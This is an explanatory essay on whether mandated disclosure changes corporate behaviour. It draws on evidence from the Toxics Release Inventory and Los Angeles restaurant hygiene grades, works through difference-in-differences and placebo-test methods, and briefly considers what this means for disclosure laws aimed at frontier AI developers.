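# Does mandated disclosure change what companies do? Evidence from other industries and what it means for frontier AI

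## How a duty to disclose is meant to change a company, and how to tell whether it did

A disclosure mandate is a legal duty on a company to publish specified information or report it to an authority. Nutrition panels on packaged food, the quarterly accounts of listed companies and public registers of factory pollution all exist because of such duties. The United States Congress required food makers to label ingredients accurately in 1906, after journalists described filthy conditions in meatpacking plants. It required companies that sell shares to the public to disclose their finances in 1933 and 1934, after the stock market crash. Legislators like disclosure mandates because they only have to decide what a company must reveal, not how it should run its business. They hope that the company will then behave better of its own accord, and sometimes it does.

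Much of the vocabulary for studying these duties comes from *Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil. They use "targeted transparency" to mean a mandate to disclose standardised facts about named products or practices to reduce a specific risk or improve a specific service. By their count, the US federal government alone adopted 133 such policies between 1996 and 2005 (*Sunlight Solution*, The American Prospect).

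Mandated disclosure differs from several similar practices. A company that advertises its safety record discloses voluntarily and chooses which facts to share. A warning label such as "keep out of reach of children" gives an instruction without the evidence behind it. Freedom-of-information laws treat access to government files as an end in itself and don't target a particular risk.

The most important difference between a duty to disclose and a rule that sets a standard of conduct can be seen in workplace safety, where American governments have tried both, along with financial incentives. Factory laws, beginning with one in Massachusetts in 1886, set specific requirements such as shields on machinery, and inspectors enforced them. Workers' compensation, from 1902, made employers with more injuries pay higher insurance premiums, in effect a tax on accidents. In 1983 federal regulators added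 disclosure by requiring employers to tell workers about the hazardous chemicals around them. Unlike the factory laws, this rule does not require employers to change how they work. An employer who posts an accurate hazard sheet has obeyed it in full and can go on using the same solvent in the same way for years, so any pressure to change has to come from people who read the sheet.

### The action cycle

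Fung and colleagues call the company that must publish the discloser, and anyone who might act on what it publishes a user. The chain that joins them is the action cycle. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, broke it into six steps, which are easiest to follow in Los Angeles County, where restaurants have had to post a hygiene grade since 1998:

1. The county adopts the rule.
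2. A letter, A, B or C, appears in the restaurant's window.
3. A passer-by sees the letter and takes it into account.
4. She eats somewhere else.
5. The manager notices that takings have dropped, and connects the drop with the C.
6. The manager cleans the kitchen.

The cycle can be completed without achieving the policy's purpose, so the authors distinguish a policy's effects from its effectiveness. Suppose a shopper sees the new nutrition label on a packet of cookies. If she keeps choosing by price and taste, the label has no effect. If she switches to a brand with less sugar but more saturated fat, or buys a healthier brand and eats twice as many, the label has an effect, but her risk of heart disease does not fall. Congress introduced the labels to reduce chronic disease, so they are effective only if people's diets become healthier.

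On this account, the cycle depends on embedded information, which reaches users when and where they make a decision, in a form that fits how they already decide and lets them compare products. Users must also understand the facts, care about them and have some choice to exercise. A hygiene grade is little use in a town with one restaurant. The chemical hazard sheets did badly on nearly every count. In one study, workers understood only about 60 per cent of what the sheets contained. Most workplaces had no union to interpret the rest, and workers who did see the danger could seldom change jobs or persuade a manager to change the chemical.

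The company has to meet similar conditions. Managers respond if users' reactions affect something they care about, such as sales, the share price or reputation, if they can tell what caused those reactions, and if they are able to improve. A cereal maker whose sugary brand loses customers may blame a rival's advertising. A car maker can understand why buyers are leaving and still need three or four years to bring out a model that is less likely to roll over. American law on plant closures doesn't produce a response from the company at all. Employers must give 60 days' notice of a closure or mass layoff, and workers understand the notice, but management made its decision long before.

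Users and disclosers may also have different goals from legislators. Many shoppers used nutrition labels to lose weight, which gave food companies a less clear signal about saturated fat. Disclosers can also game the published figure, improving it without improving what it is meant to measure.

*Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) lists situations in which governments should use something other than disclosure. They include cases where a risk has no agreed metric or cannot be communicated clearly, where the agency lacks the capacity to run a disclosure system, and where a hazard is so serious that an uneven public response would be unacceptable. For mercury in food, the paper favors a ban.

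### Who can make a company move

The diner is the simplest user of disclosed information. Several other groups can also put pressure on a company, so a study that looks at only one group may miss the effect of disclosure.

- Customers buy from someone else, or stop buying.
- Investors sell the shares or demand a higher return, which makes capital more expensive for the company.
- Staff leave, ask for more pay to cover the risk, or press for a safer process.
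- Neighbours and campaigners bargain with the company in public, or take its figures to the press.
- Regulators and legislators use the reports to choose whom to inspect, or to argue for stricter rules.
- Rivals see how they compare and compete on the published measure.
- The company's own managers learn something about their business, or act before anybody outside has reacted.

These groups often get disclosures through an information intermediary, a person or body that collects, checks, simplifies or ranks disclosures for others. Analysts, journalists and environmental groups can all play this role. Few private investors, for example, work through a company's accounts unaided.

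Unlike the other channels, the managers' channel needs no outside reader. When Congress made companies report their toxic emissions, some chief executives said that having to sign the report made them think about the total for the first time, and some chemical companies began cutting emissions before the press and public had responded. So even where the common complaint that nobody reads disclosures is true, the mandate may still have worked. Early action also makes an effect harder to date, since a company may have changed course before the first figures appear.

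### Eight ratings and their critics

*Full Disclosure* uses published research to rate eight American policies. It calls a policy "highly effective" if most users and disclosers changed their behaviour significantly in the intended direction, and "moderately effective" if a substantial portion did, but with gaps or unintended consequences. It also scores how far users and disclosers made the information a regular part of their decisions.

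| Policy | Embedded in users' decisions | Embedded in disclosers' decisions | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | High | High | Highly effective |
| Restaurant grades, Los Angeles | High | High | Highly effective |
| Mortgage lending | Moderate to high | Low day to day, high at mergers | Highly effective |
| Nutrition labels | High for some, low for others | Moderate | Moderately effective |
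| Toxic releases | Low | Low to moderate | Moderately effective |
| Workplace chemicals | Low for workers, moderate for firms choosing suppliers | Low for decisions about workers, moderate for decisions about suppliers | Moderately effective |
| Hospital report cards, New York and Pennsylvania | Low | Low to moderate | Ineffective |
| Plant closures | Low | Low | Ineffective |

The pattern supports the theory, but less strongly than the table suggests. The book covers eighteen policies, but its ratings and most of its insights into success and failure rest on these eight. The authors chose them because evaluations existed, and all eight were mature policies with strong public backing, so mandates that faded early or were never studied are missing. The authors also drew their conditions from cases and then scored cases against those conditions, which is a weaker test than applying the theory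 to new policies. Some of the ratings also depend heavily on judgement. Toxic releases and hospital report cards have identical scores for embeddedness but different verdicts, and the only difference in their scores is that the report cards did slightly worse on obstacles, such as misreading by patients. The report cards are rated ineffective although the authors list four studies that found them effective.

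Clifford Winston, an economist at the Brookings Institution, raised a harsher objection in *The Efficacy of Information Policy* (2008). He found no persuasive evidence that any of the policies had worked, and called government information policies "weak solutions in search of a problem". He thinks market forces and the threat of lawsuits probably do at least as much for consumers. Where government does have a role, he prefers other tools, such as charges on pollution or vigorous enforcement of the laws against discrimination.

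Researchers disagree about whether disclosure improved mortgage lending. A 1975 law, which Congress strengthened in 1989, requires banks to publish data on their home loans by race, gender, income and neighbourhood. Fung and colleagues point out that community groups used the data to build public cases against particular banks, that regulators considered it when a bank wanted to merge, and that banks tended to improve their lending before applying to merge. Winston replies that the data omitted applicants' credit histories and debts, so a gap in approval rates could not by itself establish discrimination. He adds that the gap in home ownership between white and minority families narrowed by only 2 percentage points between 1989 and 1998, and that lower interest rates and a better economy could account for that.

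Both sides cite work by the same two economists, Raphael Bostic and Brian Surette. Neither side can separate the effect of the disclosure mandate from that of the Community Reinvestment Act, the law under which regulators weighed a bank's lending record before a merger. Disclosure and regulation together may well have shifted lending, but how much disclosure contributed on its own is unknown.

Winston's standard is strict, and a lack of proof that mandates help does not show that they fail. He says further research could change his conclusion. He also allows that a mandate might help in one setting, where most firms in an industry are willing to reveal their quality but each fears retaliation, or a general scare, if it goes first. His example is fast food, where no chain gains by starting a public argument about food poisoning.

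### Measuring the difference

Much of this disagreement is about method. Winston, for instance, objects that food-borne illness was falling across the country in the same years, so the letter grades posted in restaurant windows may not have caused the fall in Los Angeles.

One of the two things a researcher must show before crediting a mandate is a real effect, meaning a change in what the company does and not only in what it reports. Reports can most easily change without a change in conduct when a company measures itself. For example, a plant that adopts a new method of estimating its emissions can report a large fall while emitting as much as before. The best protection is to use an outcome that the discloser does not record, such as hospital admissions, an inspector's findings or readings from an air monitor that someone else owns.

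The other difficulty is working out what would have happened without the mandate. Emissions also fall for other reasons, such as new technology, recessions and other laws, and a before-and-after comparison attributes the whole fall to the mandate. Researchers therefore use a comparison group of companies or places not under the mandate to estimate what would have happened without it. The standard method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the regulated group over the same period.

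Suppose a mandate covers some plants and leaves others out. Emissions from the regulated plants fall from 100 units to 70. Over the same years emissions from the unregulated plants fall from 100 to 80. Then:

(70 − 100) − (80 − 100) = −30 − (−20) = −10

The mandate accounts for 10 of the 30 units cut. The other 20 would have been cut without it, so a ministry that credited the mandate with a 30 per cent cut would be claiming three times its actual effect.

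The estimate of 10 depends on the assumption that the regulated plants' pollution would also have fallen by 20 without the mandate, which nobody can observe. Researchers usually check whether pollution in the two groups moved in parallel in the years before the mandate. If the unregulated plants cut pollution partly because their owners feared being regulated next, the mandate caused some of their drop of 20, and 10 is too low. If a second law applied only to the regulated plants in the same year, that law may have caused some of the 10.

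The estimate also depends on whether the changes are compared in units or in percentages. If the regulated plants had started at 200 and fallen to 140, subtracting in units would put the mandate's effect at 40 units, while subtracting in percentages would put it at 10 percentage points, or 20 units. And if half of the original estimate of 10 came from a new estimating method, the real effect is 5, which comparing reported figures will not show.

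Researchers can estimate the effect of disclosure on share prices with an event study, which measures how prices move, beyond the general market, in the days around an announcement. If a chemical company's shares drop 3 per cent on the day a pollution register appears, and the market's movement would account for a drop of 1 per cent, the remaining 2 per cent is the estimated response to the news. Share prices did fall after the first American toxic release figures came out, though Fung and colleagues found little evidence of a lasting market response. Such a fall gives managers a reason to change but does not show that they have. Event studies can also miss a law's effect, because investors often expect the law and prices may move before the days studied. Allen Ferrell found no rise in returns after Congress extended disclosure duties to more companies in 1964, and suggested that the market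 might have anticipated the benefits. Winston thought this explanation was too generous to the law.

### Why the question now concerns AI

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are now also subject to laws that consist mainly of duties to publish and report. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the rules that require periodic private reports from developers. The action cycle fits this industry awkwardly because there are few such companies, so a dissatisfied customer has few alternatives. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) raises the same problem for disclosures about training data, and adds that developers can relabel or reprocess a dataset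 without using less sensitive material. Few members of the public can judge a safety evaluation, so the likely readers are regulators, researchers, specialist evaluators and rival developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also relies on expert and institutional readers in its argument for public disclosure, with governments, media, civil society and academic researchers working from clear standards. It acknowledges some scholars' fear of "transparency washing", in which companies publish more but change nothing of substance.

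## Checking whether reported reductions are real: the Toxics Release Inventory

The Toxics Release Inventory is a public register of the toxic chemicals that American factories, power plants and mines release each year. Reported releases fell by almost half in its early years, and supporters of disclosure have cited that fall ever since. The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory* (2012) calls the register the most famous example of regulation by disclosure. However, the polluters supply the figures themselves, so the reported reductions are open to doubt.

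Congress created the register through the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, after two accidents. In December 1984 a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, killing an estimated 2,000 people and injuring 100,000. Later estimates of the death toll are far higher. Soon afterwards a pesticide leak in West Virginia put 150 people in hospital. *Disclosure as a Regulatory Instrument for the Environment* (Bui and Helgeson, 2007) says the law was originally meant to help communities, health workers and emergency crews prepare for a similar accident. The register became known as a way of controlling pollution later, when the reported figures started to drop.

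### What a plant has to report

The U.S. Code's *Toxic chemical release forms* (2011) requires a plant to file a form each year for every listed chemical that it manufactured, processed or otherwise used above a threshold quantity. The first forms, covering 1987, were due in July 1988. A plant reports how many pounds it released to air, water and land, injected underground, and sent elsewhere for disposal or recycling. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then publishes the figures.

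The reporting duty applies to sites that have at least ten full-time employees and belong to a covered industry. At first, it covered only manufacturing. The EPA later added federal facilities and, from the 1998 reporting year, seven more industries, including mining and power stations that burn coal or oil. The chemical list has grown from about 300 substances to more than 650. More than 21,000 sites reported for 2024, according to EPA (2025).

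The thresholds depend on what the plant does with the chemical. The federal rule, which J. J. Keller's *Thresholds for reporting* (2026) reproduces, began in 1987 at 75,000 pounds for chemicals that a plant manufactures or processes. The current thresholds are:

- 25,000 pounds a year for a chemical that the plant manufactures or processes, unchanged since the 1989 reporting year.
- 10,000 pounds a year for a chemical that the plant uses in some other way, such as a solvent for cleaning parts.
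- Much smaller amounts for the most persistent substances, including 100 pounds for lead, 10 pounds for mercury and a tenth of a gram for dioxins.

The EPA is still adding to the last group. A threshold of 100 pounds applies from January 2026 to one of the PFAS, a class of long-lasting industrial chemicals, according to Oklahoma Farm Report's *EPA Expands Toxic Chemical Reporting, Strengthening Transparency on PFAS Pollution*.

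Plants can report their releases using monitoring data they already have or a reasonable estimate, without measuring anything new, and many calculate their releases from how much they produce. The EPA checks few of the results. Bui (2005) writes in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* that the agency's quality surveys covered about 50 plants. Bui also found plants whose reported total was smaller than the sum of its parts. Researchers widely regard the 1987 figures as unreliable, so most start from 1988.

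### A fall with nothing to compare it to

Between 1988 and 1994 reported releases fell by more than 45 per cent. They fell by more than half in 22 states and rose in only three states and the District of Columbia. In 1996 the EPA described the right-to-know programme as one of the country's "most common-sense, cost-effective tools" for protecting health and the environment. The EPA's *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025) reports a fall of 54 per cent between 1998 and 2023, although Borst (2025), a reporter at E&E News, pointed out that releases had risen by about 10 per cent since 2021.

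These are all before-and-after figures, and the register has no comparison group. Nobody tracked toxic releases nationally before 1987. Plants outside the mandate do not report, so nobody knows whether their releases fell too. Lori Bennear, an economist who has worked on the register for many years, makes this point in a project statement for the Triangle Research Data Center.

What is left is to go through the explanations one at a time. A plant's reported releases can fall because:

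- it pollutes less, out of concern for how people will react to its figures
- it pollutes less for some other reason, such as another law, new equipment or lower output
- it estimates or classifies its waste differently
- its use of a chemical slips below the reporting threshold
- it switches to a chemical that is not on the list
- it closes, perhaps because production has moved abroad.

Only the first of these is the effect that supporters of disclosure have in mind.

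### Plants that vanish from the record

If a plant uses 10,100 pounds of a cleaning solvent one year and 9,900 pounds the next, and a tenth of it escapes into the air each year, its releases fall from 1,010 pounds to 990, a cut of 2 per cent. But the plant must report only if it uses more than 10,000 pounds, so it files a form in the first year and none in the second. The register shows 1,010 pounds in the first year and nothing in the second, an apparent cut of 100 per cent.

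A few such plants can distort a total. If ten plants each start at 1,010 pounds and three of them slip under the threshold in this way, the reported total falls by 30 per cent, from 10,100 pounds to 7,070, even though no plant has lied or broken a rule. Actual releases fall by only 0.6 per cent, to 10,040 pounds.

The federal inventory doesn't show how often this happens, because plants report what they release and not what they use. Under a 1989 law, Massachusetts asks for both. It also asks plants that stop reporting a chemical to explain why, though answering is optional. Bennear, then publishing as Lori Snyder, used these records in a paper for EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004). She found 3,758 cases between 1990 and 1999 in which a plant reported a chemical one year and not the next. Plants gave a reason in 1,271 of them.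 In two-thirds of those, the plant was still using the chemical, but in amounts below the reporting threshold. Only 87 plants said they had replaced the chemical with something else.

For the plants that gave no reason, Snyder predicted one from their industry, the year, their past releases and how close they had been to the threshold. She then calculated the fall in Massachusetts under three assumptions about the plants that had dropped below the threshold.

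| Assumed releases after dropping below the threshold | Fall in releases at the plant's own site, 1990–1999 | Fall in all releases, including waste sent elsewhere, 1991–1999 |
|---|---|---|
| None, as the register implies | 75.7% | 53.9% |
| Declining at the average rate of plants still reporting | 68.2% | 36.4% |
| Unchanged from the last report, for ever | 43.1% | 30.9% |

On the last assumption, roughly 40 per cent of the reported fall is an artefact of the threshold. The published version, *What do we really know* (Bennear 2008), gives the same figure, which people often quote without the "up to". On the middle assumption, the artefact is about a tenth of the fall for on-site releases and a third for all releases. Counting only the plants that said they had gone below the threshold, the threshold can explain at most 15 to 17 per cent of the fall.

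The extreme case is more plausible than it looks. When plants rose above the threshold again, they reported on average 796 pounds more of the chemical than when they had stopped reporting, although these plants may differ from those that stop permanently. The federal rules also leave more room for this problem than the Massachusetts rules. In Massachusetts, once a plant has to report any chemical, a single 10,000-pound threshold applies to its total use of each other chemical. Elsewhere, a plant can stop reporting a chemical while still processing almost 25,000 pounds of it.

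On-site releases in Massachusetts did fall, probably by a good deal. The reporting thresholds distort comparisons between plants more than they distort this trend. Campaigners and regulators use those comparisons to identify the worst polluters. When Snyder sorted plants into four equal groups by total releases, up to 45 per cent landed in the wrong group. Of the plants that looked cleanest, 66 per cent moved to a dirtier group when she added back the missing releases at their last reported level.

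### Estimates, substitutes and pounds

A plant can also lower its reported figure by changing its estimates, and air monitors can help catch this. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006) compared reported air releases with readings from nearby EPA monitors and found that the two did not always move together. They also checked the reported figures against Benford's law, which holds that in most collections of naturally varying numbers, about 30 per cent begin with a 1 and progressively fewer begin with each higher digit. Some of the figures broke this pattern, a sign that plants had used rules of thumb, as Moulton, Sanders and Wentland (2018) recount in *Toxic Assets*.

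This comparison with monitor readings is the nearest thing to an independent audit of the register, and it justifies caution about the size of any reported cut. It does not prove widespread deceit, and because monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and neighbouring factories, a mismatch does not show that any one plant misreported. Earlier work by John Brehm and Hamilton found most reporting violations at sites that released little, which suggests ignorance of the rules more than evasion. *Freedom of Information and Corporate Pollution* (Cordis, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), which cites that work, adds that the EPA can penalise a plant for misreporting but not for the amount it reports. That removes one reason to under-report, though a plant may still do so if it worries about the reaction of its neighbours or the local paper.

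Substitution is harder to trace because the inventory has no record of unlisted chemicals. Bui ruled it out for oil refineries, which can hardly replace crude oil with something else, but other industries have more freedom to substitute. There is also some evidence that production moved abroad. John Tang, an economist at the Australian National University, found that after a chemical joined the list, American trade shifted towards imports from poorer countries. Tang measured where goods came from, so the pollution abroad is an inference.

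Even a real cut in pounds may do little for health, because a pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another. A plant that replaces a large quantity of a mild solvent with a small quantity of a potent one looks cleaner in the inventory. Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp report in *Information Disclosure Policy* that when state governments circulated the figures more widely, pounds released fell but the risk to health barely changed.

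### Other laws were cleaning up the same plants

Ordinary regulation is the most serious alternative explanation for the reported reductions. In the late 1980s and 1990s, federal law already limited common air pollutants such as soot, sulphur dioxide and the volatile organic compounds that form smog. Equipment that captures volatile organic compounds also captures benzene, a toxic member of the group. A refinery that installed such equipment to comply with the Clean Air Act would therefore report lower toxic releases even if disclosure had no effect on its behaviour.

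Bui tested this on refineries by linking their reports to confidential census data on what each plant produced and spent. Refineries had become much cleaner, and not because they were producing less. But their toxic releases to air rose and fell with their emissions of common pollutants. Toxic releases were lower at refineries that spent more on controlling those pollutants, and they varied with whether the refinery was in an area with stricter air rules. Bui concluded that disclosure may have contributed, but that the toxic reductions were largely a by-product of conventional rules.

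One of her results supports a larger role for disclosure. Refineries in states that had set a numerical goal for cutting toxic releases were significantly cleaner, relative to output, than refineries elsewhere. She thinks the register most probably worked by giving state and local governments figures they could use to make stricter policy. However, the comparison is between states, and those that adopt such goals may differ from others in other ways that affect refineries.

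Printed circuit boards, which carry the components in electronic devices, are a more puzzling case. American makers reported a fall of more than 96 per cent in toxic releases between 1988 and 2003, while competition from cheaper Asian producers put them under pressure to avoid extra costs. Bui and Helgeson tracked only the 58 chemicals listed throughout the period, so changes to the list would not affect the trend. Some of the fall came from the closure of the dirtiest plants, and they could not tell whether the register or market conditions had caused those closures. But releases per board also fell by almost 90 per cent, from 0.03 pounds to 0.004.

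Regulation explains part of this. Bui and Helgeson estimate that in counties that failed national air standards, where plants face stricter rules, releases would have been 125 to 245 per cent higher without those rules. They also credit the Clean Water Act, because toxic releases to water that the act covered fell by almost 100 per cent. But releases to water that the act did not cover fell by 97 per cent, which weakens that evidence. The air estimates are also open to doubt, because plants in counties that met the standards started out much dirtier, cut their air releases by more, and had caught up by 2003 without the stricter rules.

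Those rules therefore don't fully explain the fall, and disclosure is one possible cause. Cuts were larger in states with a reduction goal, even though most of those states had no penalty for missing it. Bui and Helgeson infer that companies may have acted to head off stricter laws, and they attribute a significant fraction of the fall to the register, directly or indirectly. A voluntary federal scheme makes it harder to identify the cause. The EPA invited more than 7,500 companies to cut releases of 17 chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995, and it used the register to measure their progress.

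Companies themselves also cited regulation. In a survey from the early 1990s, the two reasons plants gave most often for cutting their releases were regulatory compliance and employee health.

### Investors and neighbours

If the register worked through its readers, investors' reactions should be visible in share prices. James Hamilton (1995) ran an event study around the first publication of the figures in June 1989 and found that companies on the register lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen (1997) found that the companies whose shares had dropped most later cut their emissions by more than others in their industries. Together, the two studies trace most of an action cycle, from publication to investors' reactions to emissions cuts.

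Bui found a flaw in the share-price evidence. Event studies normally count each company as a separate observation, which is reasonable when companies' news comes out on different days. But the EPA published every company's figures at once. If the oil price fell that day, oil companies' shares would fall together, and those falls would amount to one observation. Studies that ignore this overstate the certainty of their results. After correcting for it, Bui found no significant loss for oil companies around the publication dates, and those on the register did no worse than those that were not. She examined only one industry, so Hamilton's result may hold in others, but it needs more support.

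The fall in share prices may not have caused the later cuts. Investors may have marked down the companies that already faced the most expensive clean-up, and those companies would have cut more anyway. In the chemical industry, where Madhu Khanna and colleagues (1998) found that share prices reacted to repeated publication, companies responded partly by sending more waste off site. That is a gain if the waste goes to a recycler, but sending it to someone else's landfill mostly just moves it.

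House prices offer a cleaner test of whether the register told people anything new. Early studies in Massachusetts and around Philadelphia found no consistent effect when the first figures came out in 1989. *Toxic Assets*, by Moulton and colleagues, looks at May 2000, when the register first included power stations, mines and the other newly added industries. The reported national total nearly tripled, to 7.3 billion pounds. These plants had already been polluting, so people got new information without, as far as anyone knows, any change in pollution. Using records of individual home sales, the study found that prices dropped immediately near the most toxic plants, but only within a few miles of them. An earlier version, based on postcode areas, put the fall in median prices at 2 to 3 per cent.

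Local home buyers evidently took notice when the news was large enough. But a fall in nearby home prices costs the plant nothing unless the owners complain or sue. Bui points out that it could even help the company if it wants to buy the land.

### How much credit the register deserves

The best recent estimate concerns a related kind of openness, state freedom-of-information laws, which cover environmental inspection records among other files. Cordis and colleagues scored each state's law on ten features, such as fees, deadlines and penalties for agencies that refuse requests. They then used a difference-in-differences design for 617 listed companies from 1991 to 2020, comparing a company's toxic releases in a state that had changed its law with releases in states that had not.

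A one-point rise in the score was associated with a fall of about 3.5 per cent in releases per employee, though the paper's introduction gives 5 per cent for emissions. The two groups had moved in parallel before the laws changed. The result also held for 396 pairs of plants in the same industry that were within 100 kilometres of each other, across a state border. The effect was concentrated in states with more corruption and more lenient environmental policy, where outsiders presumably had the most to find.

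This study is much stronger evidence of cause than anything about the register's first years. But the register was in force in every state throughout, so the study measures the effect of also letting outsiders see how officials deal with polluters, not the effect of the register itself. Its emissions data come from the register too, and a company that expects closer scrutiny might revise its estimates as well as its processes.

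The pattern fits the refinery and circuit-board studies, which suggest that published figures matter most when a government might act on them. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, an article in the California Law Review, similarly finds that disclosure rules with some legal force behind them do better than those that rely on persuasion or the market. Campaigners may help too. In the same EPA proceedings as Snyder's paper, Michael Kraft, Troy Abel and Mark Stephan compared states using data on 11,353 plants and found that membership of conservation groups was the best predictor of the ratio of plants cutting releases to plants increasing them. This is a correlation, and people who join such groups may also elect stricter governments.

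The evidence indicates that toxic releases from American industry fell after 1988, though by less than the register shows, and that disclosure probably caused an unknown share of the fall. There is no good evidence that disclosure alone halved toxic pollution. There is also no good evidence that it did nothing, since companies may have made their largest changes before the first figures came out.

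Congress phased in the reporting duty by size, with a threshold of 75,000 pounds in the first year, 50,000 in the second and 25,000 in the third. In principle, plants not yet covered could have served as a comparison group for estimating the mandate's effect, but they didn't have to report their releases and nobody else was measuring them.

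## Finding a fair comparison: restaurant hygiene grades

Restaurant hygiene grades are easier to study than toxic releases for two reasons. Restaurants do not keep the records of who goes to hospital with food poisoning, so they cannot lower the count by changing how they report it. Los Angeles County also introduced grades in 1998 while the rest of California did not, so researchers could compare the two. The apparent finding that disclosure made people healthier depended on which part of California served as the comparison group, but it went almost unchallenged for about fifteen years.

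### The Los Angeles result

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county's supervisors voted for grade cards, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. County inspectors already scored kitchens out of 100, taking off five points for food at the wrong temperature, for example, and three for signs of cockroaches. Now they also issued a card showing an A for 90 or more, a B for the 80s, a C for the 70s, and the numerical score for anything lower. The county's 88 self-governing cities could choose whether to make restaurants display the card, and most soon required it.

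Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined the county's inspection records with restaurants' sales tax payments and California's hospital admissions. Average inspection scores rose from about 75 to about 90 between 1996 and 1998, but much of that rise came from changes in scoring. Dropping a subjective overall mark in July 1997 alone added about 8 points. After adjusting for this and a smaller change in March 1998, they estimated that compulsory cards raised scores by 4.4 points, or 5.3 per cent. This estimate came mostly from comparing scores before and after the cards were introduced, because the whole county began issuing them at once.

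The revenue evidence was stronger because inspectors visited at random times, so restaurants still waiting for their first card could serve as a comparison group. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. Compulsory display then raised revenue by 5.7 per cent at A restaurants, nearly $15,000 a year for an average one, and by 0.7 per cent at B restaurants. Revenue at C restaurants fell by about 1 per cent.

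Jin and Leslie recognised that higher scores did not prove that kitchens were cleaner. After the cards came in, scores bunched at exactly 90, the lowest A. The most likely explanation was that inspectors were overlooking a violation when a restaurant had only just missed the grade. Jin and Leslie therefore also looked at hospital admissions, which inspectors could not influence. In 1998, admissions for digestive illnesses that nearly always come from food fell by 13.3 per cent in Los Angeles County and rose by 3.2 per cent in the rest of California. Admissions in the county for other digestive illnesses rose by 2.9 per cent. Using their full statistical model, they estimated that compulsory cards cut admissions for food-borne illness by 20 per cent. They also used the revenue data to argue that restaurants must have improved, because diners moving to cleaner restaurants could not explain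 the whole fall.

Posting letter grades in restaurant windows seemed to have improved health, and the finding made Los Angeles the standard example of disclosure that works. Fung and colleagues based much of their account of embedded information on this result. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two law professors who think mandated disclosure usually fails, treated restaurant grades as a promising exception. In an online appendix to their later critique, Ho and colleagues identified 44 jurisdictions in seven countries that had considered restaurant hygiene disclosure since 2003. People cited the Los Angeles result in 27 of those debates, including one in San Francisco over showing inspection results on the review site Yelp.

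### An outbreak before the grades

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, came across the problem while planning a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and the surrounding King County. His team found that even if grades cut hospital admissions by 20 per cent, as in Los Angeles, the trial would probably miss the fall because admissions varied so much from year to year. They wondered why Los Angeles had been different, and in 2019 Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader published their answer in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*.

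Ho and colleagues first reproduced Jin and Leslie's result, then collected more data. Jin and Leslie used hospital admissions from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended these to 1983–2009 and added illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report by law, which are far more numerous. In the late 1990s, Los Angeles County averaged 213 hospital admissions for salmonella a year, compared with 1,701 laboratory-confirmed cases.

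The longer records show one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history. It peaked in Southern California around 1994, just before Jin and Leslie's data begin, and did not affect Northern California. Its main source appears to have been contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. Egg producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter safety rules, and cases in the south fell for the rest of the decade. Salmonella accounted for 61 per cent of the food-borne admissions in the original study, so the end of the outbreak sharply reduced the total.

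Neighbouring Orange County had no restaurant grades. Its salmonella cases, per 100,000 people, followed those of Los Angeles closely:

| Year | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

A simple difference-in-differences for the first year of grading gives:

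(16.1 − 20.0) − (12.0 − 20.3) = −3.9 + 8.3 = +4.4

Taken at face value, this comparison implies that the grade cards caused 4.4 extra cases per 100,000 people. That is implausible, and a comparison of two counties over one year is too crude to support it. But anyone who looked only at the Los Angeles column, or compared Los Angeles with counties the outbreak did not reach, would credit the grades with a fall in cases that also happened in the neighboring county.

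### Testing a policy that never happened

A placebo test checks for this kind of mistake. The researcher runs the same analysis on a place or period in which the policy did not change. If the analysis still shows an effect, something other than the policy is producing it.

Ho and colleagues reran Jin and Leslie's analysis as though the rest of Southern California had adopted grades in 1998, with Los Angeles in the comparison group. None of these counties changed its policy during the period. San Diego and Riverside had graded restaurants for decades, and some others had never done so. The analysis still estimated that compulsory grades had cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness there by about 24 per cent. The same method and data gave a statistically indistinguishable 27 per cent for Los Angeles.

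Jin and Leslie's original equation also omitted a term. They used other digestive illnesses, from ulcers to haemorrhoids, as a second comparison group. A full version of this method, called a triple difference, takes the difference-in-differences for food-borne admissions and subtracts the difference-in-differences for the other illnesses. Without the missing term, the equation treated both kinds of illness as following the same trend outside Los Angeles, when food-borne admissions there were falling and the others were rising.

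The omission matters most when the comparison group is the rest of Southern California. The changes below are in logarithms, which for small numbers are close to percentage changes divided by 100. With separate trends, the calculation is:

(−0.19 − (−0.19)) − (0.08 − 0.09) = 0.00 + 0.01 = 0.01

That is practically no effect. The original equation gives both illnesses outside Los Angeles the same trend, −0.05:

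(−0.20 − (−0.05)) − (0.09 − (−0.05)) = −0.15 − 0.14 = −0.29

This would be a fall of about a quarter. Nearly half of it comes from illnesses that have nothing to do with restaurant hygiene.

With the corrected equation, compulsory cards still appear to cut admissions by about 18 per cent in the original years when the comparison group is all of the rest of California. When Ho and colleagues added campylobacter, the other main bacterial cause of food poisoning, the estimate shrank to about 10 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. Salmonella then made up less of the total, and Los Angeles and the rest of the state followed more similar paths before 1998.

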